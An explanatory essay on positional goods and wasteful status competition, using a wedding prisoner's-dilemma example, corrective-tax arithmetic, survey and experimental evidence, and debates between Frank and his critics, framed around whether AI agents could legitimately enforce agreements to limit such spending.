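# Could Advanced AI Legitimately Enforce Agreements to End Wasteful Status Competition?

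## The question and a worked example

Status competition is effort or spending whose purpose is to rank higher than other people, in their eyes or one's own. It can include buying a house bigger than the neighbours', wearing a smart suit to a job interview, or holding a wedding that guests talk about for years. Rank differs from most things people want because nobody can produce more of it. When one family moves up, another moves down, so if every family spends more to move up, the ranking may barely change while everyone ends up poorer. Economists have written about this kind of competition for more than a century, but advanced AI raises a new question. If people would all be better off agreeing to stop, could AI systems hold them to the agreement, and would anyone have the right to use AI that way?

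### Goods that people value by comparison

Much of the vocabulary comes from three books. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen described the pursuit of wealth as a race for reputation that nobody can finish, because everyone is trying to get ahead of everyone else. The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), where he argued that economic growth cannot give everyone the things that only a few can have. In *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985), the American economist Robert Frank traced how concern for status shapes people's salaries, their spending, and many of their laws and customs.

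A positional good, in Frank's sense, which economists commonly follow, is one whose value to its owner depends largely on how it compares with what others have. The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, argues that Hirsch instead meant a scarce good in fixed or nearly fixed supply, such as an Old Master painting or access to the seashore, which people may want for its own sake. Frank's sense fits weddings better, since florists and caterers can supply as many lavish weddings as families will pay for, and only the top place in the ranking is scarce. But Hirsch's sense also matters to anyone hoping to end wasteful competition because, as Tyssedal argues, people with no interest in status can still end up in a wasteful contest if they all want one of a few good jobs and each studies longer to get it.

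Comparison with others matters more for some goods than for others. Frank illustrates this in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) with two hypothetical choices. In the first, a person can live in a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000, or in a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000. Frank reports that most people choose the smaller house, which is bigger than its neighbours. In the second, a person can have four weeks of vacation a year while others get six, or two weeks while others get one, and most people choose the four weeks. Frank concludes that housing is a positional good and vacation time is a nonpositional one. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what people do with their own money, but the difference between the two answers is harder to dismiss, because whatever distorts one should mostly distort the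 other as well.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. A positional externality is the loss that one person's spending causes others by lowering their relative standing. Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, gives the example of job candidates who start wearing expensive custom-tailored suits to interviews. The other candidates now make a worse impression, even though their own clothes haven't changed, so it makes sense for them to buy better suits too. Once they all have, each candidate has less money and the same chance of getting the job as at the start.

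Parents can be drawn into competitive spending on housing without being vain. Frank points out that in the United States, the cost of sending a child to a school of average quality is closely tied to the price of the average house in the community. Parents who don't care how big their house is may still have to match what other parents spend.

Frank compares status competition to a military arms race. Two rival nations each divide their resources between weapons and ordinary consumption. Having fewer consumer goods than the rival is unpleasant, but a country with fewer weapons may lose its independence. So each arms to keep up with the other, and neither is any safer. If countries minded falling behind in consumption as much as falling behind in arms, the two concerns would cancel out and there would be no race. In Frank's account, families likewise shift money towards things that others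 compare, such as houses, and away from things that others mostly don't, such as free time. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Hirsch's book in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, describes a similar problem at the circus, where one man stands on tiptoe for a better view and eventually the whole crowd is on tiptoe.

The military comparison is imperfect because rival nations have no government above them to make them keep a treaty. Families usually do have a government that could enforce a limit, so the argument is over whether it should.

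### Two families and two weddings

Suppose two neighbouring families with the same circle of guests are each planning a wedding. A plain wedding costs 4,000 and a lavish one 10,000. A family gains the equivalent of 8,000 if it outshines the other and loses the same amount if it is outshone. If the weddings are alike, neither family gains or loses standing.

| | The neighbours choose plain | The neighbours choose lavish |
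|---|---|---|
| **The family chooses plain** | −4,000 each | Family −12,000, neighbours −2,000 |
| **The family chooses lavish** | Family −2,000, neighbours −12,000 | −10,000 each |

If only one family is lavish, it pays 10,000 and gains 8,000 in standing, a net loss of 2,000. Its plain neighbours pay 4,000 and lose 8,000 in standing, a net loss of 12,000.

If the neighbours hold a plain wedding, the family ends up at −2,000 with a lavish wedding and −4,000 with a plain one. If the neighbours hold a lavish wedding, the family ends up at −10,000 with a lavish wedding and −12,000 with a plain one. A lavish wedding is therefore better by 2,000 whatever the neighbours do. The same is true for the neighbours, so both families hold lavish weddings and end up at −10,000, though each would prefer the −4,000 they would get if both weddings were plain.

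Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two arrested robbers, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) labels the four payoffs T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for cooperating together, P (punishment) for defecting together, and S (sucker's payoff) for cooperating alone. The dilemma exists whenever T > R > P > S. In the wedding example, T is −2,000, R is −4,000, P is −10,000 and S is −12,000.

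The exact figures could be wrong and the trap would remain, as long as each family still ranked the outcomes in the same order. A lavish wedding costs 6,000 more than a plain one, and the trap arises because outshining the other family and avoiding being outshone are each worth more than that. If each were worth only 5,000, both families would choose plain weddings without any agreement.

On the same figures, a family that switches from a plain wedding to a lavish one gains 2,000 and imposes an externality of 8,000 on its neighbours. Together they are 6,000 worse off, which is exactly the extra price of the wedding, because the family's gain in rank cancels the neighbours' loss. Families with several children might agree to take turns holding the lavish wedding, but each would then average −7,000 a wedding, which is worse than the −4,000 they would get if every wedding were plain.

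Weddings are a realistic case. Halliday (2021), in *Positional Consumption and the Wedding Industry*, notes that average spending on ceremonies has risen substantially in developed economies in recent decades, and he treats this spending as a form of positional competition. He also says that an expensive wedding can signal commitment to the relationship as well as wealth. The example above leaves this out, because it assumes that the extra 6,000 buys only rank. If the money also buys a better party or a believable sign of devotion, some of it is not wasted, and measuring how much is a separate problem.

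### Why a bare promise fails

The obvious remedy, a mutual promise to hold plain weddings, does not by itself change what a family stands to gain or lose. A family still gains 2,000 by breaking its promise if its neighbours keep theirs, and saves 2,000 by breaking it if they break theirs. Each family knows that the others face the same temptation.

Two families can settle on an agreement over dinner, but a larger group may never reach one at all. Frank writes that job candidates might all agree that some restraint on suits would be useful, but that it is often impractical for them to negotiate it.

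People sometimes do better than the theory predicts. In early 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times, and the players did not defect in every round. Repetition helps because a player can answer a betrayal in one round with a betrayal in the next. This threat is weaker between families arranging weddings, because each has few to arrange, though a family will meet its neighbours on many other occasions.

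Field evidence supports this. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) observed that people who share fisheries, forests or irrigation systems often make credible commitments without relying on an outside authority. In their own experiments, some groups could only talk, some could only penalise one another, and some could do both. Any penalties came from the members themselves, which is a third option besides an unenforced promise and an outside enforcer. The wedding figures leave out conscience, gossip and the neighbours' resentment. If together these cost a promise-breaker the equivalent of more than 2,000, the promise holds without an enforcer. They are likely to be weaker among strangers, or where nobody can tell what a wedding cost.

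### Enforcement and the right to enforce

Enforcing an agreement means finding out who has broken it and penalising them. The enforcer is whoever does this, whether a person, an institution or an AI system. In the example, any penalty above 2,000 is enough to deter a lavish wedding, provided it is certain to be imposed. With a penalty of 3,000, a lavish wedding leaves a family at −5,000 if the neighbours are plain and −13,000 if they are lavish. Plain is the better choice in both cases, so both families choose it. Each ends up 6,000 better off than in the race, and nobody pays the penalty.

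Suppose, however, that the threat comes from a rich landowner whom neither family asked for help, and who has men to collect the money. The sums are the same, but many people would still say that the landowner had no right to make the threat. The landowner may lack legitimacy, which is the right to make and enforce a rule, as distinct from the power to do so or the rule's good effects.

The word has a second use that causes confusion. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime was legitimate if its subjects believed in its authority. Philosophers more often ask whether the authority is justified, and they disagree about what would justify it. Two of the accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010) lead to different conclusions about the landowner. John Locke held that nobody can come under another's political power without their own consent, so the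 landowner, who lacks the families' consent, fails his test. Joseph Raz held that authority is normally justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. Both families already have a reason to avoid wasting 6,000, and the landowner's rule helps them act on it, so the landowner comes much closer to passing Raz's test.

Proposals to limit status spending therefore raise three questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others:

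- **Would a limit help?** People would have to be better off if everyone kept to it. In the wedding example they are, because the figures make it so.
- **Would it work?** Families might hide what they spend, or hold plain weddings and compete over honeymoons instead. If each honeymoon costs an extra 6,000, everybody obeys the limit and nobody saves anything.
- **Does anyone have the right to impose it?** The landowner's rule helps and works, and this question is still open.

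Frank, who favours intervention, treats these as separate questions. He accepts John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and argues that many positional externalities are harms of that kind. But he adds that preventing harm is necessary but not sufficient to justify intervention. Free societies permit plenty of hurtful speech because suppressing it would do more damage. He also prefers a tax to a commission that vets rich households' building plans, because he thinks the commission might be a costly intrusion.

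### Where AI comes in

An AI system could take on any part of an enforcer's work. It could monitor what families spend, negotiate a limit that all of them accept, set the rules, or impose penalties. These are separate powers, and a family might welcome an AI system that negotiates the limit but object to one that reads its bank statements.

Current AI models already act as agents, carrying out tasks on a person's behalf instead of only answering questions. *Project Deal* describes a marketplace that the AI company Anthropic ran for staff in its San Francisco office for a week in December 2025, in which its model, Claude, did all the buying and selling. Claude interviewed employees about what they might sell or buy, and each person's agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled with one another. They struck 186 deals, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong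 balls, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

Ordinary shoppers now use such agents too. Nicole Mousicos (2026) writes in *Agentic AI* that the success of Meta's Muse agent suggests consumers want AI to make purchases for them, although retailers may not want agents on their sites. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* (2026), by contrast, reports that big retailers are embracing the practice, while technology experts urge people to think twice before handing over a credit card.

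AI agents can therefore already negotiate and make payments on behalf of the people they serve. Holding those people to an agreement is different, because an agent that enforced the wedding pact would have to refuse a family's order for a lavish wedding on the basis of an earlier promise that the family now regrets.

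## When competition for status is wasteful

By assumption, the extra 6,000 in the wedding example bought only rank. Most real contests produce something else as well. Two laboratories may race to make the same vaccine, and only one can come first, but patients benefit whichever one wins. Rank is zero-sum, meaning that one person's gain is always someone else's loss, but the effort people put into competing for it may still be worthwhile.

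### What makes a contest wasteful

The legal scholar Richard McAdams, in *Relative Preferences* (1992), argues that competition for rank is harmless unless three conditions all hold. People must want positions that they could not all hold, however wealthy they became. They must be competing with money or time that could have satisfied some other wish. And it must be too difficult for them to agree to stop.

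McAdams takes an example from the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, in which parents can buy growth hormone for their children. Two families each want to have the taller child. If both buy the hormone, both children grow taller but neither gains on the other, and both families have less money for things like encyclopedias. McAdams acknowledges that height has some practical benefits, such as being able to pick apples without a ladder, but he treats them as exceptions.

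The families waste money even when one of them wins. Suppose the winner spends x, the loser spends y, and the winner's lead depends only on the difference. The winner could have had the same lead by spending x − y while the loser spent nothing, so the waste is (x + y) − (x − y), or 2y. If one family spends 10,000 on the hormone and the other spends 7,000, they spend 17,000 for a lead that 3,000 would have produced, wasting 14,000. The wasted share of the total rises as the loser's spending approaches the winner's.

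The first condition, that people's wishes for rank conflict, fails more often than one might expect. If one person wants to be top, another wants to be average and a third doesn't care, all three can be satisfied. Two people can also each feel superior if one cares about strength and the other about wit. Because wit is hard to measure, more than half of a group can believe they are in the wittier half. Wishes for rank conflict most when everyone uses the same measure and can see where each person stands, as with wealth or published class rankings.

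On the third condition, McAdams imagines a man, Jones, who wants one of the nicest cars on his block and pays his neighbours not to buy better ones. By paying, he reveals that their cars bother him, and everyone knows his car looks good by comparison because he paid them. Paying openly for status therefore tends to destroy it. Larger groups also face the usual problems, such as people who let others make the sacrifice and people who hold out for a bigger payment.

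One defence of status competition is that people have to earn what they spend, so wanting to outdo the neighbours makes them produce more for everyone else. McAdams answers with the example of a plumber who values an extra hour of leisure at $25 but is offered at most $20 to work it. If he takes the job to out-earn a neighbour, he gives up something worth $25 to make something worth $20. He might still come out ahead if he rises above the neighbour, but not if the neighbour also works more. Ordinary pay already gets people to do about the right amount of work, and extra work is not a benefit in itself.

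### Weddings, sport, science and exams

These conditions suggest a practical test, which is to ask what anybody would miss if everyone in a contest cut back by the same proportion, leaving the ranking roughly unchanged. If people would miss something, it also matters whether they would have paid for it without the race, because a race for rank tends to produce too much of what people would pay for anyway but can make up a shortage of things people use for free.

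Wedding spending looks wasteful by this test, though less so than the worked example suggests. If every family spent a quarter less, guests would eat slightly plainer food and the ranking of weddings would hardly change. Halliday lists showing commitment among the reasons for spending, and a cheaper wedding might show it less strongly, but couples have other ways to show devotion.

Spectators and athletes both benefit from the effort that goes into sport, so some training is worthwhile, but the last few hours of it may not be. If every sprinter trained a tenth less, the same people would probably win and few spectators would notice the slower times, though they would notice if nobody trained at all. Doping is more clearly wasteful. As in Posner's hormone race, a drug that speeds up every runner equally doesn't change the order of finish and may damage the runners' health.

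Status competition is much less wasteful in science. Markets supply too little of the information that scholars and journalists produce, because many people use it without paying. McAdams thinks that the wish to outdo colleagues can lead them to produce more. He suggests that the Nobel and Pulitzer prizes may help in this way, as may competition among donors to be the most generous. But the rank has to come from the work itself, since scientists who wanted to rank high in income would do better to take another job. Even useful competition wastes some effort, because when two teams reach the same result a month apart, the slower team adds little beyond a check on the faster one.

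Exam cramming is the hardest of the four to judge. Students learn something, and universities find out who is likely to do well. If every student studied a tenth less, universities would see much the same ranking, so the extra hours do little for selection. Students would lose whatever they learn in those hours, which could be a lot if they are learning chemistry and very little if they are memorising the test format.

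People do seem to value what their peers learn. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) asked Americans about hypothetical situations that differed in a person's own grades, their peers' average grades, and the grades others believed the person had. People preferred situations in which their peers had higher grades, which the economists attributed to the benefits of living in a more educated society. But the answers also implied that people would give up 0.95 of a point of their own grade to have others believe it was one point higher. So there is reason to expect both useful study and a good deal of effort spent only on looking clever.

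### The tax that would correct the waste

Banning a partly wasteful contest also removes the useful part. Economists usually prefer a tax that makes each person take account of the loss they cause others. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank compares this tax to charges on polluters. The right rate depends on the degree of positionality, which is the share of the benefit from a little more consumption that comes from relative standing. It runs from 0, where people care only about what they have, to 1, where they care only about how it compares with what others have.

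Suppose that identical people each earn an hourly wage w and compare their own consumption with the average. Let B be the benefit a person gets from consuming one more unit when nobody else's consumption changes. The degree of positionality, a, is the share of B that comes from moving ahead of the average. The rest, (1 − a)B, comes from the consumption itself. If everyone consumes one more unit, the average rises and nobody moves ahead, so each person gets only (1 − a)B. The private benefit therefore exceeds the social benefit per person by aB.

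People decide how long to work by weighing what an hour's pay will buy against the leisure they give up. If the last hour of leisure is worth L, they work until wB = L. They would all be better off if they all stopped when w(1 − a)B = L. An income tax at rate t leaves them (1 − t)w for each hour, so they work until (1 − t)wB = L. Setting t = a therefore makes them stop at the better point.

A consumption tax can have the same effect. If the tax adds a rate s to every price, an hour's pay buys w/(1 + s) units instead of w. For this to equal (1 − a)w, the rate must be s = a/(1 − a). This is higher than the income tax rate only because it is a percentage of the price before tax, whereas the income tax is a percentage of everything earned.

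Suppose a = 0.3 and an extra hour of work pays 100, which the worker values at 100, with 70 coming from what the money buys and 30 from getting ahead. A worker who values an hour of leisure at 80 will choose to work, and if everyone is identical, everyone will. Nobody then gets ahead, so each person gives up leisure worth 80 for goods worth 70. A 30 per cent income tax cuts take-home pay to 70, so everyone takes the hour off. A consumption tax of 0.3/0.7, or about 43 per cent, has the same effect, because 100 now buys goods with a pre-tax price of 70. Someone who values the hour of leisure at only 60 keeps working under either tax, as they should.

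The calculation assumes the government returns the revenue in equal shares. It also leaves out saving and differences between people, which actual proposals have to deal with. When people differ, the harm done by someone's spending depends on how much others mind it, not on why the person spent the money. For example, someone who buys a huge house purely for the space still makes the neighbours' houses look small.

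### How much people compare themselves with others

All of this depends on the size of a. Researchers usually study it with a method from Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, who in 1998 published a survey of 257 students, faculty and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. One question offered a choice between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the lower income. People cared most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about their relative position in vacation time.

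Two later surveys quoted in *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, found a similar pattern. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) surveyed a random sample of Swedes and found that income and cars were highly positional on average, in contrast to leisure and car safety. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) found that houses and cars were more positional than vacation and insurance, but that people cared considerably about their relative position in those too.

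Researchers can estimate a, the degree of positionality, by finding two situations that a respondent considers equally good. Suppose someone is indifferent between earning 100 where the average is 120 and earning 85 where the average is 70. This person would give up 15 to lower the average by 50. If relative income means the gap between one's own income and the average, a is 15/50, or 0.3. Alpizar and colleagues estimated that about 45 per cent of the benefit of a higher income came from relative income.

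Bottan and colleagues found a much lower figure. They ran five experiments with 4,934 participants in total, and the main one asked about income. Each participant saw up to five pairs of situations and earned a bonus for correctly guessing which one most other participants would pick. On average, the answers implied that people would give up 0.164 per cent of their own income to lower the average income of their peers by 1 per cent. This figure can stand in for a degree of positionality, although the economists do not call it that, because it measures how much of the gain from a 1 per cent raise would disappear if everyone else got the same raise.

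| Degree of positionality | Income tax | Equivalent consumption tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.164 (Bottan and colleagues) | 16% | 20% |
| 0.30 (the example above) | 30% | 43% |
| 0.45 (Alpizar and colleagues) | 45% | 82% |

The range is too wide to determine a tax rate. The averages also hide the fact that the effect runs in different directions for different people. Bottan and colleagues estimated that 59 per cent of participants preferred poorer peers and 41 per cent preferred richer ones, perhaps because richer peers can pay for better public services.

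A more basic weakness of hypothetical choices is that people may not tell the truth about status. Bottan and colleagues asked one group to guess what others would choose and a different group to choose for themselves. On average, the guesses favored being seen as richer, but people choosing for themselves preferred to be seen as poorer. The economists think that people were embarrassed to look vain, which is plausible. But asking people to predict others' choices may exaggerate how much anyone cares about status, because in earlier research that the economists cite, most people said that status mattered more to others than to themselves.

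*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* criticizes these surveys more broadly. It argues that the answers depend on how the survey is built and how much the respondents know, and that people's actual choices show they care about real income, not relative income. Even a truthful answer doesn't reveal why the person gave it. Someone who picks the house that is bigger than its neighbours may be thinking of status, or may assume that it comes with a better school.

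Frank relies on behaviour as well as surveys. He cites a study by David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite in which women whose sister's husband earned more than their own husband were 16 to 25 per cent more likely than others to look for paid work. He also notes that the median newly built American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, while the median earner's spending should have risen by only about 15 per cent between 1979 and the time he was writing. He argues that the rich built bigger houses, which changed what people slightly below them thought was normal, and so on down the scale. The finding about sisters is harder to explain without comparison than the growth in houses, which could have had other causes, such as easier mortgages.

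### Products that people use and wish away

Imaginary incomes are a long way from anything people buy. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) got closer by offering American college students money to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts for four weeks. According to the 2023 version of the paper, they first asked each student how much they would need to be paid to quit alone, and then how much they would need if the other participating students at their university were quitting too. Finally, they asked whether the student would want payment, or would themselves pay, to have all the participating students quit, including themselves. The researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university.

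The table gives the average payment users wanted, as reported in the appendix to Bursztyn and colleagues' paper. A negative number means users would have paid.

| | Quit alone | Quit when others are quitting | Have everyone quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TikTok** | $55 | $39 | −$24 |
| **Instagram** | $47 | $37 | −$6 |
| **Maps apps** | $49 | $41 | $17 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave while others stayed, but would have paid $24 for everybody to leave together. This is the same trap as in the wedding example. The researchers included maps apps to check whether students disliked technology companies in general or the questions had pushed them towards negative answers. In either case, the last figure for maps should have been negative too, but it was not.

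The Instagram result is much weaker, because the 235 users' answers varied so widely that their average of −$6 can't be distinguished from zero. When the sample includes inattentive students and those who regretted their answers, 61 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on their platform's existence.

On average, students thought a mass deactivation of Instagram had about a 45 per cent chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely gave more negative valuations, which suggests that the valuations understate the trap because some students doubted the deactivation would happen.

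These students may not have been competing for status. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a summary of the research for the Brookings Institution, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report that the most common reason students used a platform they wished did not exist was fear of missing out. Being left out of a conversation is different from ranking below the people in it. The experiment is good evidence that people can be stuck using a product they would rather nobody had, but weaker evidence that concern about rank keeps them using it.

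Luxury brands are a closer match. In September 2023 the same researchers asked 500 Americans whether they would prefer a world with or without brands such as Gucci, Chanel and Rolex. Among people who had bought a luxury brand for themselves, 44 per cent preferred a world without them, as did 69 per cent of those who had not. No money was at stake, and only about 155 of the 500 were owners. Bursztyn and colleagues also point out that some owners may like one brand but be willing to give it up to get rid of the others. And a ban would take the brands away from the more than half of owners who did not want them gone.

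The researchers compared answers to this kind of question with results from the TikTok experiment. Users who said they would prefer a world without TikTok would have paid an average of $42 for everyone to quit. Those who preferred a world with TikTok would still have paid an average of $15 for the same thing. The hypothetical question therefore identifies the people who feel most trapped, but the second group's answers are hard to reconcile unless they would like a four-week break from TikTok but wouldn't want to lose it for good.

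### Frank and his critics

Frank's argument works only if some goods are more positional than others. The tax derivation assumed that people compare consumption but not leisure. If they also compare leisure, with a degree of positionality b, an hour of leisure is also worth less to society than to the person taking it. The best stopping point becomes w(1 − a)B = (1 − b)L, and the correct income tax falls to (a − b)/(1 − b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the tax is about 22 per cent. If b is also 0.3, the tax is zero, and if b is higher, the government should subsidise work.

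In *Assume the Positional* (2006), the economists Andrew Kashdan and Daniel Klein accept that positional goods are scarce but call several of Frank's assumptions shaky, including the assumption that leisure is much less positional than the things he wants to tax. People do compare holidays, and a month in the Maldives can impress the neighbours as much as a car. In surveys, people cared about their relative position in vacation time, but less than in houses and cars. The objection is therefore a good argument for a lower tax. It would defeat the tax altogether only if leisure were as positional as consumption, and most of the survey evidence suggests that leisure is less positional.

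Kashdan and Klein make the same point about government. Public office is a ranking too, and politicians can spend tax money competing for it. Frank would like the revenue to pay for things such as public education, medical research and inspecting the cargo containers that enter American ports, which he regards as less positional than bigger houses. Their objection does not affect the basic case for the tax, which works even if the government returns all the money. It is stronger against Frank's claim that public spending would be an improvement.

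They also argue that people develop their own ways of limiting the waste without a government. McAdams notes, for example, that people tend to judge themselves by whatever they are good at, so a poor musician and a rich dentist can each feel ahead. Frank's best answer is that many rewards, such as a place at a decent school, depend on relative spending however people feel about it. Voluntary restraint is more likely to work for weddings, where the rewards are mostly psychological, than for housing near good schools.

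The economist David Friedman (2010) objected more bluntly. He argued on his blog that if people cared about rank as much as Frank thinks, the rich should want to grind down the poor, and Barack Obama's plan to extend health care to the uninsured should have been political suicide. Frank replied that if people took pleasure in others' poverty, middle-income families would spend hours looking around poor neighbourhoods to cheer themselves up. He added that people compare themselves mainly with those close to them. His reply answers Friedman's point about the very poor but leaves open how someone would feel about a neighbour or a colleague falling behind.

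Frank (2006) replied to Kashdan and Klein in the same journal with *Taking Libertarian Concerns Seriously*, which addresses their complaint that he lacked libertarian sensibilities. The two sides disagree partly about who has the burden of proof. Kashdan and Klein, following Adam Smith, put it on anyone who proposes coercion, while Frank puts it on anyone who claims that people are better off when money moves from medical research to larger houses.

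## What counts as an agreement

The burden of proof that Kashdan and Klein place on anyone who proposes coercion would be much lighter if the people facing it had agreed to it, and supporters of limits on status spending often describe them as agreements. The argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone is worse off in the race than under a limit that applied to all.
2. Everyone would therefore accept the limit, provided that it bound the others too.
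3. Enforcing the limit only carries out what each person wants.
4. So enforcing it wrongs nobody.

Any of the premises can fail in real groups, and the failure is easy to miss because people use the word "agreement" for many things: a signed promise, a majority vote, going along with a custom, and a guess about what others would say if asked.

### Working hours, helmets and treaties

John Stuart Mill made an early version of the argument in Book V of *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He asked readers to suppose that factory workers could all cut their day from ten hours to nine and still earn as much, or nearly as much. All of them might then want the shorter day, but a worker who stopped after nine hours while the others worked ten would lose either the job or a tenth of the wages.

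Mill doubted that a general agreement among the workers would hold without a law, unless public opinion punished offenders about as harshly as a law would. If nearly everyone stopped at nine hours, anyone who worked a tenth would get the old day's pay for the first nine hours and an extra hour's pay for the tenth. Mill would have preferred a nine-hour custom that left people free to work longer, but he expected so many to do so that the custom would collapse and everyone would work ten hours for the old wage. A law could prevent this by assuring each worker that the others would stop too. It would put the workers' own judgement into effect instead of overruling it. Mill was not recommending such a law, and his argument assumes that the workers really have decided they want it.

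The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) described the same problem among ice hockey players in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. After Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a stick, one player told Newsweek that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he went without one because the other players did. He added that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear helmets. Green's teammate Don Awrey vowed to wear one whatever anybody said, but he did not do so.

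Frank compares status competition to an arms race, and a limit on it to an arms-control treaty that could leave every side better off, according to *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), a blog summary of one of his papers. In *Social norms as positional arms control agreements* (1998), he extends the comparison to random drug tests for athletes, rules about the age at which children start kindergarten, and the way students ostracise "nerds". Governments negotiate a treaty and can refuse to sign it, but a rule can have the same effect without anyone having agreed to it. For example, the ostracism may well reduce how much other students feel they have to study, but the nerds never agreed to it.

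### Who would gain from a limit

The first premise is about everyone, so a single loser is enough to make it false. The economist Ed Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, worked out who loses. In his model, people with different incomes divide their money between visible goods and everything else, and they care about the size of the gaps between their visible spending and other people's. A person's status is

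S = −αD − βA

where D measures how far others outspend the person on average, and A measures how far the person outspends others. The number α is positive when people dislike being behind. If β is negative, they also enjoy being ahead, and Hopkins calls their preferences rivalrous. If β is positive, being ahead makes them uncomfortable, though no more than being behind does, and he calls this inequity aversion.

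Hopkins compares the spending people choose for themselves with the spending that would maximise total well-being, leaving incomes as they are. If people have rivalrous preferences, moving from the first to the second means everyone spends less on visible goods and is better off. Under inequity aversion, the same move makes someone worse off, usually the richest but in some cases possibly the poorest.

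A small cut in everyone's spending shows why. People have already chosen the amount that suits them best, so trimming it slightly barely affects them, and they gain or lose mainly from other people's cuts. If preferences are rivalrous, poorer families gain because the gap above them narrows, and richer families gain because those below them fall further behind. But if being ahead makes people uncomfortable, the richest family gains nothing from the others' restraint. It has nobody above it to envy, and cuts by poorer families only make it feel guiltier. Hopkins compares the rich to a factory that pollutes a river but suffers no harm itself, because everyone affected lives downstream. Making the factory pay may be a good idea, but it will leave the factory worse off.

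The richest also lose if people compare themselves only with those above them, and Hopkins cites a study of consumer behaviour by Drechsel-Grau and Schmid that found this pattern. He also cites experiments by Iriberri and Rey-Biel in which the largest single group of participants showed no concern about how they compared with others, though most participants showed some. People who don't compare gain nothing from a neighbour's restraint, and they lose if a limit stops them from buying something they like. The first premise is therefore probably false in any large group, even where a limit would help most people.

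In the wedding example, a limit on spending can leave the current winner worse off. Suppose one family is so rich that its lavish wedding always outshines its neighbours' lavish wedding. Without a limit, the rich family spends 10,000 and gains 8,000 in standing, ending up at −2,000, while the neighbours end up at −18,000. If a limit makes both weddings plain and equally impressive, both families end up at −4,000, so the rich family loses 2,000 and the neighbours gain 14,000. The neighbours could pay the rich family 3,000 to accept the limit, which would leave both better off than without it. If the rich family took the money, the two would have a real agreement.

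Without the payment, the case for the limit rests on how much the neighbours gain. Frank argues this way about housing. He asks whether top earners would lose more from restrictions than middle-class families would gain, and thinks the top earners would lose little if all their houses were slightly smaller. He may be right, and that would be a reason to override the top earners' objections, but it would not show that they have none. Compensating them could also be awkward. In Hopkins's inequity-averse case, a scheme that left everyone better off and paid for itself would have to tax the ordinary consumption of the poor to subsidise that of the rich.

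Other people may lose for reasons unrelated to wealth. If a family would pay an extra 7,000 for a big party, regardless of rank, a limit that saves it 6,000 leaves it 1,000 worse off. Newcomers may need a display more than well-known old families do, and they arrive after the others have settled the terms. Parents usually make the promise about weddings, though their children are the ones who marry.

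### Wanting a limit and accepting it

The second premise can fail even if everyone would gain. Schelling asked how many people must restrain themselves before they benefit from it, assuming that nobody else joins them and that everyone is in the same position. Suppose there are eleven families instead of two. A family with a plain wedding loses 800 in standing for each of the other ten weddings that is lavish, and a family with a lavish wedding gains 800 for each that is plain. A plain wedding still costs 4,000 and a lavish one 10,000.

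| Families that agree to be plain | Each plain family | Each lavish family |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −10,000 |
| 3 | −10,400 | −7,600 |
| 4 | −9,600 | −6,800 |
| 11 | −4,000 | – |

An agreement is worthwhile for its members if four families join, so the limit can do some good without binding everyone. But the seven families who stay out do even better, because a family gains 2,000 by being lavish, whatever the others do.

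This makes a refusal hard to interpret. A family that won't join may dislike the limit, or it may want the limit but hope that only the others will keep it. Supporters of enforcement tend to see refusers as free riders, while critics tend to see them as honest objectors. A conditional commitment can help tell them apart. It is a promise that binds only if enough others make it, and software could hold it until then. If all eleven families must sign before anyone is bound, a free rider gains nothing by refusing, because refusal leaves everyone at −10,000. Anyone who still refuses either expects to lose from the agreement or is holding out for a payment. But one family can then block the agreement for everyone.

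At the moment of enforcement, the family wants a lavish wedding, so the third premise, that enforcement only carries out what people want, has to mean that an earlier wish outranks a later one. That is reasonable if the family made a promise. Even libertarians, who object to most government coercion, usually accept that people can be held to their promises. The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib (2011), says that people should be free to bind themselves, for example by accepting a restaurant's dress code or signing a long-term life insurance contract. But if the family never promised anything, the enforcer is overriding the family's stated wish in favour of one that somebody else has attributed to them.

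Some people want to be compelled, as well as wanting the result. Schelling mentions an article about high school proms in which some boys would never have chosen to rent a tuxedo but liked being forced to wear one. Hockey players gave vanity as one reason for playing without helmets, yet nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a plain wedding that would look poor or stingy as a family's own choice may look normal if the rules require it. This is a good argument for enforcement, because a family can't get that benefit by deciding alone to hold a plain wedding.

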